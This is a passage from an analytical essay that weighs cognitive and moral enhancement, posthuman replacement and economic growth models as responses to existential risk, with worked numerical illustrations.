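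Walker's two categories also omit disasters that reasonable people cause together. Governments can reach the disarmament impasse, for example, without being stupid or vicious. More intelligent negotiators might find a way out, but they would still have to trust one another.

Rubin's main complaint is that the argument is almost a tautology, because if the programme produces smarter and more virtuous beings, of course they will do smarter and more virtuous things. Premise 2 is about the danger of pursuing the programme, which includes the danger that it fails. Suppose the risk of annihilation is 10 per cent if nobody tries to create posthumans, 5 per cent if the attempt succeeds and 20 per cent if it fails. The attempt then reduces the risk only if it has more than a two-in-three chance of success. Walker describes success but does not estimate how likely it is.

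Rubin also doubts that posthuman virtue would look like virtue to us, because our virtues suit the kind of beings we are. Rubin's example is a cat that does not understand that being fed less is good for it. The owner is still helping the cat, so benevolent posthumans could protect us even if we didn't recognise their benevolence. But if we couldn't tell benevolent posthumans from dangerous ones, we wouldn't know when to stop creating them.

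A reader who replied to Rubin raised the more ordinary objection that the most intelligent, wise and good people do not run the world today, and that Walker does not explain why they would if technology had created them. Malicious people would also still exist. To make us safer, the enhanced people would have to gain power over dangerous people or invent defences against them.

### Risks that people may be unable to understand

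Torres's case for posthumans begins with the limits of the human mind. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. A chimpanzee, for example, cannot learn a human language. Some philosophers therefore distinguish problems, which we could solve in principle, from mysteries, which we could not. Torres hopes that enhancement would turn some of our mysteries into problems.

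In July 2010, on *Philosophical Fallibilism*, Torres announced a forthcoming paper, *Risk Mysterianism and Cognitive Boosters*, which applies this idea to existential risk. It describes two constraints on our ability to assess and control such risks. One is the type of problem, since we may lack a concept we need to understand it. The other is the problem's size or complexity, since it may have too many parts for one person to keep in mind, even if each is easy to understand.

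Torres (2016) gives the fullest statement of the worry about missing concepts in *A New Doomsday Argument*. A chipmunk cannot conceive of a supernova or a gamma-ray burst, and it doesn't know that it can't. Our brains evolved too, so we may be surrounded by dangers that we are equally unable to conceive of. Torres adds that our long survival is no evidence against such dangers, since every species that asks the question has survived so far. Torres concludes that we should raise our estimates of the risk of annihilation, and that we have a strong reason to create a superintelligence that could recognize the dangers we cannot.

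For natural hazards, this conclusion is too strong. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' limit on natural extinction already covers unknown hazards, and the bias that Torres describes hardly changes it in most of their models. In 2005, the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the bias with another method, which also works for hazards that nobody understands. If cosmic disasters often sterilised planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, since later planets would rarely have time to produce observers. Because Earth formed fairly late, they calculated that such disasters probably strike a given planet less than once in a billion years.

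Hazards that people create are different, because we have no long record of surviving them. In April 2010 Torres argued on *Philosophical Fallibilism* that enhanced minds could better judge the dangers of, for example, the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Physicists were confident that it was safe, but Torres pointed out that later generations often reject confident scientific opinions. The physicists also argued, depending less on theory, that cosmic rays have struck the Sun, the planets and dense stars at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. We can't reason this way about mirror bacteria or advanced AI, because they have no natural equivalent. Risk mysterianism is most worrying for new technologies like these.

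Even there, altering the brain may not be the best remedy. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science*, distinguish what an unaided brain can grasp from what people can understand with writing, mathematics, instruments and one another's help. We can combine these aids in endless ways, so they ask anyone who calls something a permanent mystery to show that no combination would bring us closer to solving it. They also note that we can represent something accurately without finding it intuitive. Physicists cannot picture an electron as quantum mechanics describes it, but they can predict its behaviour very precisely.

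Torres's chipmunk analogy gives only weak support for the claim that we face similar limits, because people have libraries and computers and chipmunks do not. Better tools could address both of Torres's constraints, although Boudry and colleagues do not show that we can understand everything. Research teams already solve problems too complex for any one member. The superintelligence that Torres recommends in 2016 could be a machine, which a society could build without altering any people. Steady-as-she-goes would allow that in principle.

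### Whether greater intelligence would make people safer

Torres had become more doubtful about cognitive enhancement by September 2018. In an article for Slate, Torres distinguishes destroying humanity by mistake (error) from doing so deliberately (terror), and expects enhancement to help mainly with error. People with higher IQs tend to have better health and a lower risk of early death, perhaps because they make fewer dangerous mistakes. This evidence is indirect, since they also tend to have more money and education, and avoiding accidents at home is very different from managing a laboratory that handles lethal viruses.

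Cognitive enhancement might also prevent some terrorism. The psychologist Steven Pinker credits rising IQs with part of the decline in violence, because abstract reasoning helps people see things from others' point of view. But Torres calls cognitive enhancement a "mixed bag", pointing out that many killers, including Kaczynski, have been intelligent and well educated. Environmental extremists may be right that humanity is damaging the biosphere and still draw a murderous conclusion. Higher intelligence would give such people more knowledge of how to kill, and faster research would give them the means sooner.

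The net effect depends on how large each danger is to begin with. If error carries a 3 per cent risk of extinction and terror 2 per cent, an enhancement that halves the risk from error and raises the risk from terror by 50 per cent reduces the total from 5 to 4.5 per cent. If it doubles the risk from terror instead, the total rises to 5.5 per cent.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think that the harmful effect is larger. They want to prevent "ultimate harm", an event that would make worthwhile life on Earth permanently impossible. Harming people is usually easier than helping them, and as knowledge spreads, more people become able to do enormous harm, until a tiny malicious minority can destroy everyone. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, they believe that the ordinary growth of science is already bad for us on the whole, and that cognitive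 enhancement would make this worse by speeding it up. They want moral enhancement to come first, which means using drugs, genetics or other biomedical methods to make people more altruistic and just.

tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, starts from the same asymmetry between harm and help but reaches the opposite conclusion. The author works on amplifying human intelligence and hopes it will reduce the risk from AI. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but it takes a great deal of knowledge to perform an operation. So if harm requires little understanding and protection requires a lot, additional intelligence should help protection more. This matters most when we have only one chance to get something right and cannot learn from failure, as the author believes is true of AI that could kill everyone.

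Persson and Savulescu are concerned with how many people can cause a catastrophe, while tsvibt is concerned with whether anyone has the ideas needed to prevent one. If ten people in the world could now build a lethal pathogen and a general rise in intelligence increased that number to 10,000, the added danger could easily outweigh the new ideas. If 10,000 people could already build one, the same rise in intelligence might add few dangerous people but many useful researchers. Walker's claim that we have almost reached the limit of our capacity for evil would favour tsvibt's argument if it were true.

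To argue that more intelligence would help, tsvibt also uses Bostrom and Ord's "reversal test". Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would make it safer. It would be a strange coincidence if our present level were the safest, so a higher level is probably safer. But the test has little force against Persson and Savulescu, who believe that our knowledge is growing too fast for our own good. They could consistently say that humanity would have been safer with somewhat less intelligence.

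Some of the additional intelligent people might work on making AI more powerful. tsvibt replies that more intelligent researchers would be better at recognising the danger, but admits that very clever people can deceive themselves. Some AI developers already fear this danger and carry on because of their rivals, so understanding it is not always enough to make people stop.

### Improving morals

The bioethicist John Harris doubts that we need a separate programme of moral enhancement. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he argues that the only reliable ways to make people more moral are upbringing, education and forms of cognitive enhancement that improve thinking in general. Prejudice, for example, rests partly on false beliefs, which better reasoning could correct. Harris also fears that directly altering our moral dispositions would take away our freedom to do wrong, without which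 doing right would not be a virtue.

The philosopher Vojin Rakić replies that a person may come to understand that racism is wrong without becoming more motivated to act on that understanding. Torres's examples suggest a further difficulty for both sides. Someone who cares intensely about suffering and concludes that humanity should disappear may be sincere, well informed and strongly motivated to do what they think is right, and strengthening that motivation would make them more dangerous.

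In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu answer Harris's objection about freedom. If we can be free even if our choices are fully determined, moral enhancement would only make us choose well more often, as a very good person already does. If freedom requires our choices to be undetermined, no treatment could fully control them, so we would still be free. This is a good answer, but on the second view moral enhancement could never be completely reliable, which is a serious limitation if one person's choice could destroy humanity.

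Persson and Savulescu have also imagined a more reliable safeguard, a computer called the God Machine that predicts people's decisions and blocks any that would lead to an atrocity. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that it would leave us extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies the restriction. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, questions whether something can be a moral enhancement if it takes away the possibility of choosing to be good. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* makes the related point that a device that prevented people from acting could leave their immoral motives intact. Whether the machine counts as a moral enhancement doesn't matter for avoiding extinction. The problems that do matter are that nobody knows how to build one and that whoever controlled it would have power over everyone's decisions.

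Waiting for moral enhancement may also be self-defeating. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese develop Harris's warning that opposing cognitive enhancement would delay life-saving research. They argue that the same policy would delay the treatments Persson and Savulescu want, because moral enhancement depends on research too. The two kinds of enhancement may not be separable. According to *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), improving people's thinking partly involves cultivating moral qualities, because some of these are essential to thinking well.

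Others doubt that people would accept moral enhancement. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*, argues that the project would fail for the same reason its supporters think we need it. People who will not make sacrifices to prevent climate change, for example, have no obvious reason to accept a treatment that would make them want to. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu recognised that those who most needed moral enhancement would be least likely to choose it, and said that a safe and effective version should be compulsory. They have since left that question open.

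In *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, Rakić and Ćirković (2016) oppose compulsory moral enhancement. They see three possible futures: extinction, a totalitarian state that prevents extinction through surveillance, and a world of people who have freely chosen to become more moral. They prefer the third, and say the enhancement should encourage long-term thinking and respect for other people's liberty. They regard freedom as so important to being human that losing it would itself be a form of existential harm.

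But voluntary treatment would help least in their own example of danger, a hidden laboratory making new pathogens. Suppose 10,000 people can make a lethal pathogen. A hundred of them each have a one-in-1,000 chance of releasing it in a given year, and the other 9,900 each have a one-in-a-million chance. The yearly risk of a release is about 10.4 per cent. If all 9,900 of the safer people accepted a perfect moral enhancement and the dangerous hundred refused, the risk would fall only to about 9.5 per cent.

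Voluntary enhancement could do more good where the danger comes from large numbers of ordinary people, as with climate change, or from elected leaders whom better voters might replace. An enhanced majority might also be better at restraining the dangerous minority, and tsvibt suggests that greater intelligence could help in this way. But restraining people who hide their work requires some of the surveillance that Rakić and Ćirković hoped to avoid.

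### What enhancement can do now

Existing drugs have small effects on healthy people. In 2020, Roberts and colleagues combined the results of many trials and found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with larger gains in recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). Modafinil improved it by 0.12, and dextroamphetamine had no clear effect. On an IQ test, where a standard deviation is 15 points, 0.21 would be about three points, although the trials mostly tested narrower abilities.

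Preventing catastrophes is more like solving a difficult problem than like remembering a list of words, and gains on simple tests may not carry over to difficult problems. In 2023 Bowman and colleagues tested 40 healthy adults on each of these three drugs and on a placebo, asking them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit. On the drugs, the volunteers spent more time and tried more combinations, but on average they chose less valuable sets. People who had done better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate.

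Schooling has a larger effect than any of these drugs. In a 2018 analysis of data on more than 600,000 people, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by one to five points. Harris's preference for old methods fits the evidence well, at least for intelligence.

The evidence for moral enhancement is weaker. A well-known experiment in 2005 found that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people more willing to trust strangers with money. When Declerck and colleagues tried to repeat the result with a larger sample in 2020, they found no overall effect. Even if the spray worked, more trusting people are not necessarily better people, and malicious people could find them easier to deceive.

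Much larger gains are possible in theory through embryo selection. Parents produce several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and choose the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence. The expected gain is *i* × *s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the embryos, and *i* is how many standard deviations above their average the best one is expected to be. For ten embryos, *i* is about 1.5. In 2014 the researcher Carl Shulman and Bostrom assumed that a good genetic test would give an *s* of 7.5 points, for a gain of about 11.5 points. Actual tests have been much weaker. Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the embryo with the highest score would add only about 2.5 points. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was promising clients more than six points.

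Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the process. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the selected embryo's stem cells, combine them to make new embryos and select again, without waiting for a child to grow up. According to Slate, ten rounds of choosing the best of ten could raise IQ by up to 130 points. A gain that large would put people so far above anyone psychologists have tested that their IQ scores would have no clear meaning. Scientists have grown working eggs and sperm from stem cells in mice, but by the end of 2025 nobody had publicly reported doing so in humans. A genetic test based on data from ordinary people might also stop working long before the tenth round.

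Brain implants are further from enhancement, though they are impressive as medicine. By January 2026 the company Neuralink had enrolled 21 people in trials of an implant that lets people with severe paralysis control a computer by thought. In 2024 Card and colleagues described an implant that turned the attempted speech of a man with motor neurone disease into text at about 32 words a minute, with 97.5 per cent accuracy. These devices restore part of a lost ability, and healthy people would gain little from them because most people already speak several times faster than that. The closest thing to an enhancement of thought is experimental stimulation of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, which improved the recall of a small group of epilepsy patients by about 35 per cent in 2018. Many people with epilepsy have impaired memories, so healthy people might not benefit as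 much.

Small individual gains could still matter if many people had them. Bostrom calculates that a 1 per cent improvement in the performance of ten million scientists would equal adding 100,000 scientists. But this would speed up dangerous research as well as protective research, which is what worries Persson and Savulescu.

### Whether enhancement could come in time

A child whose parents selected an embryo in 2027 would turn 17 in 2045, when Torres expected the GNR revolution to culminate. Repeated selection would take much longer. If scientists could safely make human eggs and sperm from stem cells by 2035 and each round took six months, they would finish ten rounds in 2040, and the first children would turn 30 in about 2071. If Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over a century is right and the risk is spread evenly, there is an 8 per cent chance of a catastrophe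 before then, which these children could do nothing to reduce. If most of the danger falls in the next two decades, they would grow up after it had passed.

Drugs and implants could reach adults sooner, but so far their effects are much too small to produce Walker's wise leaders. tsvibt openly relies on a strategy from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which humanity somehow delays building AI until more intelligent people have worked out how to make it safe. Torres cannot easily use this argument, because it requires a long pause in AI development and Torres rejects moratoria on whole fields as unworkable. If people can maintain the pause, relinquishment is more feasible than Torres allows, but otherwise the posthumans may never have the chance to help.

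### Whether being replaced counts as surviving

Even a programme that produced capable posthumans in time might end with no human beings left. Whether that would be a success depends on what we mean by extinction. In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres distinguished several meanings of the word. In "terminal extinction" our species disappears for ever. In "final extinction" it disappears for ever and leaves no successors. If posthumans replaced us, humanity would undergo terminal but not final extinction.

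The distinction can reverse the ranking of programmes in Premise 2. The percentages below are invented to show how.

| Programme | Nobody survives | Only posthumans survive | Humans survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Steady-as-she-goes | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Transhumanism has a 10 per cent risk of final extinction, compared with 20 per cent for steady-as-she-goes. But its risk of terminal extinction is 60 per cent, three times that of steady-as-she-goes. In 2009 Torres wrote of the destruction of "our species or posthuman progeny", and seems to have counted the survival of either as success. A reader who wants human beings to continue could accept all of Torres's estimates and still choose a different programme.

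How the replacement happened would also matter. Torres uses "phyletic extinction" to describe what happens when a species gradually evolves into another. If people freely chose enhancements for themselves and their children over many generations, humanity could end this way without anyone dying early. Most of us would regard that very differently from posthumans killing us or taking what we needed to live.

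The philosopher Nicholas Agar fears the violent outcome. He argues that we think it permissible to sacrifice carrots to feed rabbits, and to harm monkeys in medical experiments that help people, so beings with a higher moral status than ours might think it permissible to sacrifice us. Rakić and Ćirković reply that morally enhanced beings would probably feel a duty towards the people who had created them. They add that even if such beings did decide to destroy us, we should accept the decision, because their moral judgment would be better than ours. Their argument therefore doesn't show that humans would survive. It also depends on defining the new beings as morally superior, which is the same weakness Rubin found in Walker's argument.

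In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, Rueda (2022) asks whether we might even have a duty to let ourselves be replaced. If only total well-being matters and each posthuman life contains twice as much as a human one, a smaller posthuman population could be better than a larger human one. Someone who accepted this reasoning might have to favour our extinction. Rueda rejects the conclusion, partly because people and animals living before the posthumans would bear the burdens of creating them. An asteroid or a war might then prevent the posthumans from existing.

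Rueda also objects that many people would refuse radical enhancement, so enhanced and unenhanced humans would probably live side by side as separate species. Nobody knows whether they would do so peacefully, and a full account of the transhumanist programme's danger has to include the possibility of a war between them.

Rueda also doubts that we can know what posthumans would value. Bostrom has suggested that we can no more imagine their capacities than a chimpanzee can imagine ours. This is close to Torres's reason for wanting posthumans, which is that they would have thoughts we cannot have. But the further their minds exceed ours, the less we can predict what they would want, including whether they would want to protect us.

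## When more technology lowers total risk

Torres admits that the transhumanist programme would be dangerous, but it might reduce the danger that remains afterwards. Whether the added risk is worth taking depends on how long the present danger would otherwise last, and therefore on how far ahead we look. Torres compares likelihoods of self-annihilation without specifying a period. A programme could make annihilation more likely over the next 50 years but less likely over the next 500, so the truth of Premise 2, which ranks transhumanism as the least dangerous programme, could depend on the period chosen.

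### State risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished "state risks" from "step risks". A state risk accumulates for as long as some condition lasts. For example, every year that countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch brings another chance of war. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from passing from one condition to another, as when people switch on the first machine much more intelligent than themselves. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* credits Ord with the term "transition risk".

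The two kinds of risk can be compared with a little arithmetic. Let *s* be the annual risk of extinction if nothing changes, *q* the one-off risk of the transition, and *r* the annual risk afterwards. The probability of surviving for *T* years is (1 − *s*)ᵀ without the transition and (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)ᵀ with it. To find when the two are equal, we take logarithms of both:

*T* ln(1 − *s*) = ln(1 − *q*) + *T* ln(1 − *r*)

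Solving for *T* gives the break-even time:

*T* = ln(1 − *q*) / [ln(1 − *s*) − ln(1 − *r*)]

When the risks are small, this is roughly *q* / (*s* − *r*), the one-off risk divided by the yearly saving.

Suppose, for illustration, that the present risk is 0.2 per cent a year and that the transition would reduce it to 0.01 per cent. If the transition itself carries a 10 per cent risk, total risk is lower with it than without it after about 55 years, or after about 364 years if the transition carries a 50 per cent risk.

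| Years | Survival without the transition | Survival if the transition carries a 10% risk | Survival if it carries a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.5% | 89.6% | 49.8% |
| 100 | 81.9% | 89.1% | 49.5% |
| 400 | 44.9% | 86.5% | 48.0% |
| 1,000 | 13.5% | 81.4% | 45.2% |

Even a very dangerous transition can therefore be safer over a long enough period, but the result depends heavily on *r*. If the transition with a 10 per cent risk only halved the annual risk, to 0.1 per cent, it would take about 105 years to lower total risk. If it reduced the annual risk to 0.19 per cent, it would take about 1,050 years, and if it left the annual risk at 0.2 per cent, it would never lower total risk.

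The fall in risk also has to last. If the annual risk dropped to 0.01 per cent for 30 years and then returned to 0.2 per cent, people would have accepted a 10 per cent risk to avoid one of less than 6 per cent. Those who survive one transition with a 10 per cent risk may also soon face another, and the chance of surviving ten such transitions is only 35 per cent. The case for the transhumanist programme is much stronger if creating posthumans is a single dangerous step than if it is the first of many.

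Torres believes that the danger is growing, which would make *s* rise over time. If it started at 0.2 per cent and grew by 2 per cent a year, the 10 per cent transition would lower total risk after about 37 years instead of 55. This strengthens Torres's argument only if the transition stops the growth, because otherwise the danger would keep rising afterwards.

People can also delay a transition. With the original figures, each year of delay lowers the chance of long-run survival by about 0.17 percentage points, because people spend another year at the higher level of risk. If a year of safety research could reduce the risk of the transition from 10 per cent to 9.5 per cent, waiting that year would improve the overall chance of survival. Making the transition can therefore be safer than never making it, even when delaying it would be safer still.

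### How growth could make a society safer

Economists have studied a similar problem in which the annual risk changes gradually as technology advances. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), a preliminary draft, presents an early model in which consumption creates danger and work on safety reduces it. In *Securing posterity*, a popular account of the model published in Works in Progress, he argues that people invest more in safety as they grow richer, so faster growth could improve humanity's chances in the long run.

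Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model so that technology creates the danger. The model leaves out natural disasters. They call the risk of catastrophe at each moment the hazard rate. The area under the hazard rate's curve over time is the cumulative risk, *X*, and the probability of never suffering a catastrophe is *e*^(−*X*). If *X* is infinite, catastrophe is certain eventually, so humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep *X* finite.

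They begin with a world in which people make no special effort at safety and the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Faster progress then shortens the time spent at each level. If a dangerous stage carries a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year and lasts 100 years, the chance of surviving it is about 82 per cent. If progress were twice as fast, the stage would last 50 years and the chance would be about 90 per cent.

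Faster progress may bring a more dangerous stage sooner, so people living then could correctly observe that it had increased the risk. But if humanity will reach that stage anyway, reaching it sooner does not add to the total risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a similar result in Aschenbrenner's earlier work, in which a larger economy is in greater danger each year, but possibly for fewer years.

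If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so accelerating cannot make it more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore conclude that acceleration either improves the chance of long-run survival or leaves it at zero. By this measure, a civilisation that lasts 200 years is no better than one that lasts 200,000, since both end in catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten a doomed civilisation's life expectancy, which most people would consider a serious loss.

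By the same reasoning, stopping at any level of technology that carries some hazard makes catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be much lower than today, but people would probably develop nuclear weapons and modern biotechnology again, and with enough repetitions they would destroy themselves. This is a good argument against a relinquishment that people later reverse, but a weaker one against a relinquishment that lasts, because the catastrophe might be very far off. If the hazard after relinquishment were 0.001 per cent a year, it would take more than 10,000 years to add up to the risk of a transition that had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe but removed the hazard completely.

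### Why richer people might buy more safety

The second part of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model adds a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. This provides a reason, missing from the first part, to think that advanced technology will be safe. Let *A* be the level of technology, which sets the most that society could consume, and let *x* be the fraction of that maximum it does consume. The rest may pay for protection such as pandemic detection, or it may be output lost because the planner has banned a dangerous process.

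In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard is proportional to *A*ᵅ*x*ᵝ, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of potential output that people consume rather than spend on safety. Their simulation sets α to 1 and β to 2. If technology doubles and people still consume everything they can, the hazard doubles. If they instead keep their consumption at its old level and spend all of the gain on safety, *x* falls from 1 to one half and the hazard halves. The model requires β to be greater than α so that people can always reduce the hazard this way. Otherwise they could make themselves safe only by reducing their consumption towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

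The planner becomes more willing to pay for safety as society grows richer, for two reasons. People have more to lose because their future is better, and each addition to their consumption benefits them less. Economists use a number called γ to measure how quickly this benefit declines. If γ is 1.5, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar about 35 per cent as much as before.

At first, consumption is so valuable that the planner gives up none of it for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner gives up more and more, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the hypothesis that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer. The curve could explain why we are in an unusually dangerous period: we are advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to make large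 sacrifices for safety.

In the simulation, the hazard rises by 2 per cent a year before the turning point but falls by only 0.4 per cent a year in the long run. Technology keeps advancing by 2 per cent a year while consumption grows by 0.8 per cent, because so much of the gain goes to safety. Someone who opposes strict regulation can't appeal to this part of the model, because growth reduces danger in it largely by making people willing to accept such regulation.

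Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ. Under the best policy, the benefit of slightly higher consumption balances the extra danger, which is proportional to the hazard multiplied by the value of civilisation's future. If γ is greater than 1, the benefit of consuming a given percentage more shrinks towards zero as people grow richer, while the value of the future approaches a ceiling. The hazard must therefore shrink too, and it does so fast enough to leave a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is time, which is too slow to keep the total hazard over time finite. If γ is less than 1, the hazard settles at a level above zero.

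Economists commonly estimate that γ is above 1, so the condition is plausible. But those estimates come from ordinary choices about income and work, so they are only indirect evidence of how a society would respond to the possibility of extinction.

Growth must also be fast enough to keep the planner's willingness to pay rising. With the simulation's values, if technology grows as a power of time, so that its percentage growth rate falls, the power must exceed five for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely. Catastrophe is still certain if technology grows in proportion to time, its square or its cube.

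In their simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present hazard at about 0.1 per cent a year. If the simulation starts in 1949, the hazard peaks around the middle of this century, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving from now on. A sudden jump in technology equivalent to ten years of growth raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. They chose several values to make the illustration clear, so the 65 per cent is not a forecast. Still, the example suggests that a large acceleration might make only a small difference even if the model is right.

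### When faster growth makes things worse

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result holds if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, or if policy adjusts to whatever does not. They give an example in which protection instead depends on institutions that improve at their own pace. Danger grows with technology as (1 + *t*)ᵏ, while protection reduces it by a factor of (1 + *t*)². If *k* is 0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If faster progress raises *k* to 1.5, the cumulative risk becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero.

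Faster growth may also be harmful when the danger comes from developing technologies rather than from having them. Suppose humanity is going to carry out 100 risky experiments. If the risk of each experiment doesn't depend on how many are done each year, doing them all in 50 years rather than 100 leaves the total risk unchanged. But if people take less care with each experiment when they do twice as many a year, the yearly risk more than doubles, and so the total risk rises. Stopping before the dangerous experiments is safest, provided that existing technology poses no danger.

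A good policy response can make acceleration safer even here, because facing more danger at once justifies more protection. One system that monitors wastewater for new diseases, for example, can warn of accidents at many laboratories. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula overstates the savings from running experiments at the same time.

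Actual policy may be far from the best available. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the real effort, because it omits the cost of regulation and of work that also prevents smaller disasters. But spending still seems far below what could be justified. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the economist and minister Andrew Leigh reports calculations by the economist Charles Jones that it could be worth spending 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce the existential risk from AI, even if future generations count for nothing. In Jones's main calculation, the figure is above 8 per cent.

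Leigh explains that societies spend so little on protection because the country that pays for it bears the whole cost, while all other countries and later generations share the benefit. Companies profit from making a technology more powerful but gain much less from defences that also protect their competitors. Growing richer does not remove these incentives or end the disarmament impasse.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that policy doesn't have to be perfect. In their main model, slowing technology reduces cumulative risk only if policy fails so badly and for so long that the failure outweighs the benefits of growth. This follows from the model, but the model doesn't show whether policy is failing that badly. Someone who thinks governments will still be neglecting these risks in a century has little reason to expect the fall in risk that the model predicts.

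A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that rushing through the dangerous period may be a mistake if the peak in risk is very high, as it might be with advanced AI. Within the model this is wrong, because the higher the peak, the more there is to gain from spending fewer years near it. The commenter's stronger suggestion is that people could lower the peak by devoting a larger share of resources to safety while growth continued at the same speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare different speeds along a given path, which does not show that the path itself is the best one.

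### A best speed instead of the fastest

In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate that minimises cumulative risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Faster growth brings both more consumption and more safety until it reaches this rate, after which people have to choose between the two.

Slowing down reduces some transition risks but leaves people exposed to existing dangers for longer. Suppose humanity needs 100 more inventions to become safe. Existing technology carries a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, and making *g* inventions a year adds 0.05 × *g*² per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a best speed arises.

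| Inventions a year | Years needed | Total risk per year | Chance of reaching safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.25% | 78% |
| 2 | 50 | 0.4% | 82% |
| 4 | 25 | 1% | 78% |
| 10 | 10 | 5.2% | 59% |

Two inventions a year is the safest speed, so a society making one a year should speed up and a society making ten should slow down. A society that stopped inventing would never become safe.

The paper finds that the safest growth rate is positive whenever existing technology poses any danger, but that rate could be much lower than the present one. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes this finding and infers that slowing progress usually makes civilisation less likely to survive, which follows only if progress is now at or below the safest speed. Leigh describes the paper's January 2026 version more cautiously, as showing that faster growth can raise or reduce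 existential risk depending on how it affects protection.

The growth models count against only some of Torres's rivals. They give a reason to reject comprehensive relinquishment, which would stop technology permanently. But steady-as-she-goes would still allow growth, so a society that followed it could become richer and spend more on safety, as the models describe.

### Whether the dangerous period will end

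The break-even calculation and the growth models both require risk to fall and stay low. The time of perils hypothesis holds that this will happen if humanity survives the present period. Its best-known statement comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who suggested that many planets may develop dangerous technology, and that some of their civilisations learn to set limits in time while others perish.

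In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that supporters of the hypothesis have not given good reasons to believe it. He calculates that if the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, humanity can expect (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries, which is four at a risk of 20 per cent and 999 at 0.1 per cent. People who think the risk is high should therefore expect a short future unless they have reason to think the risk will fall.

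This affects how much we gain by making the present century safer. If the risk remains 20 per cent a century for ever, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of human life. Thorstad then supposes that the dangerous period lasts two centuries and that the risk afterwards is 0.01 per cent a century. The same cut is worth 160 centuries. If the later risk is 1 per cent, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the cut is again worth about a tenth of a century, because humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving that long.

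Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger will last only a weekend, it makes sense to give up a great deal to survive it. If it will last a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

His main objection is that the usual reason for thinking risk is high also suggests it will stay high. Many people believe technology has put us in danger by giving us new means of destruction. Future technology will probably be more powerful, so by the same reasoning it should be more dangerous. This is a particular problem for Torres, who argues both that technology is the source of the danger and that the danger will keep growing.

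Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to control its power. Thorstad replies that they say little about how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. A more united world, for instance, would give more weight to dangers that now fall partly on other countries. He estimates that this could make existential risk at most 20 times as important to those in charge. But in his most favourable example, risk has to fall by a factor of 2,000, from 20 per cent a century to 0.01 per cent.

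Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's early growth model one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but has three doubts about it. The model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who worry about AI or engineered diseases think it comes from technology. It also assumes that moving workers and researchers into safety will reliably reduce risk, but the technology needed to deflect a large asteroid, for example, could also direct one towards Earth. Finally, the model assumes that society makes the best use of its resources.

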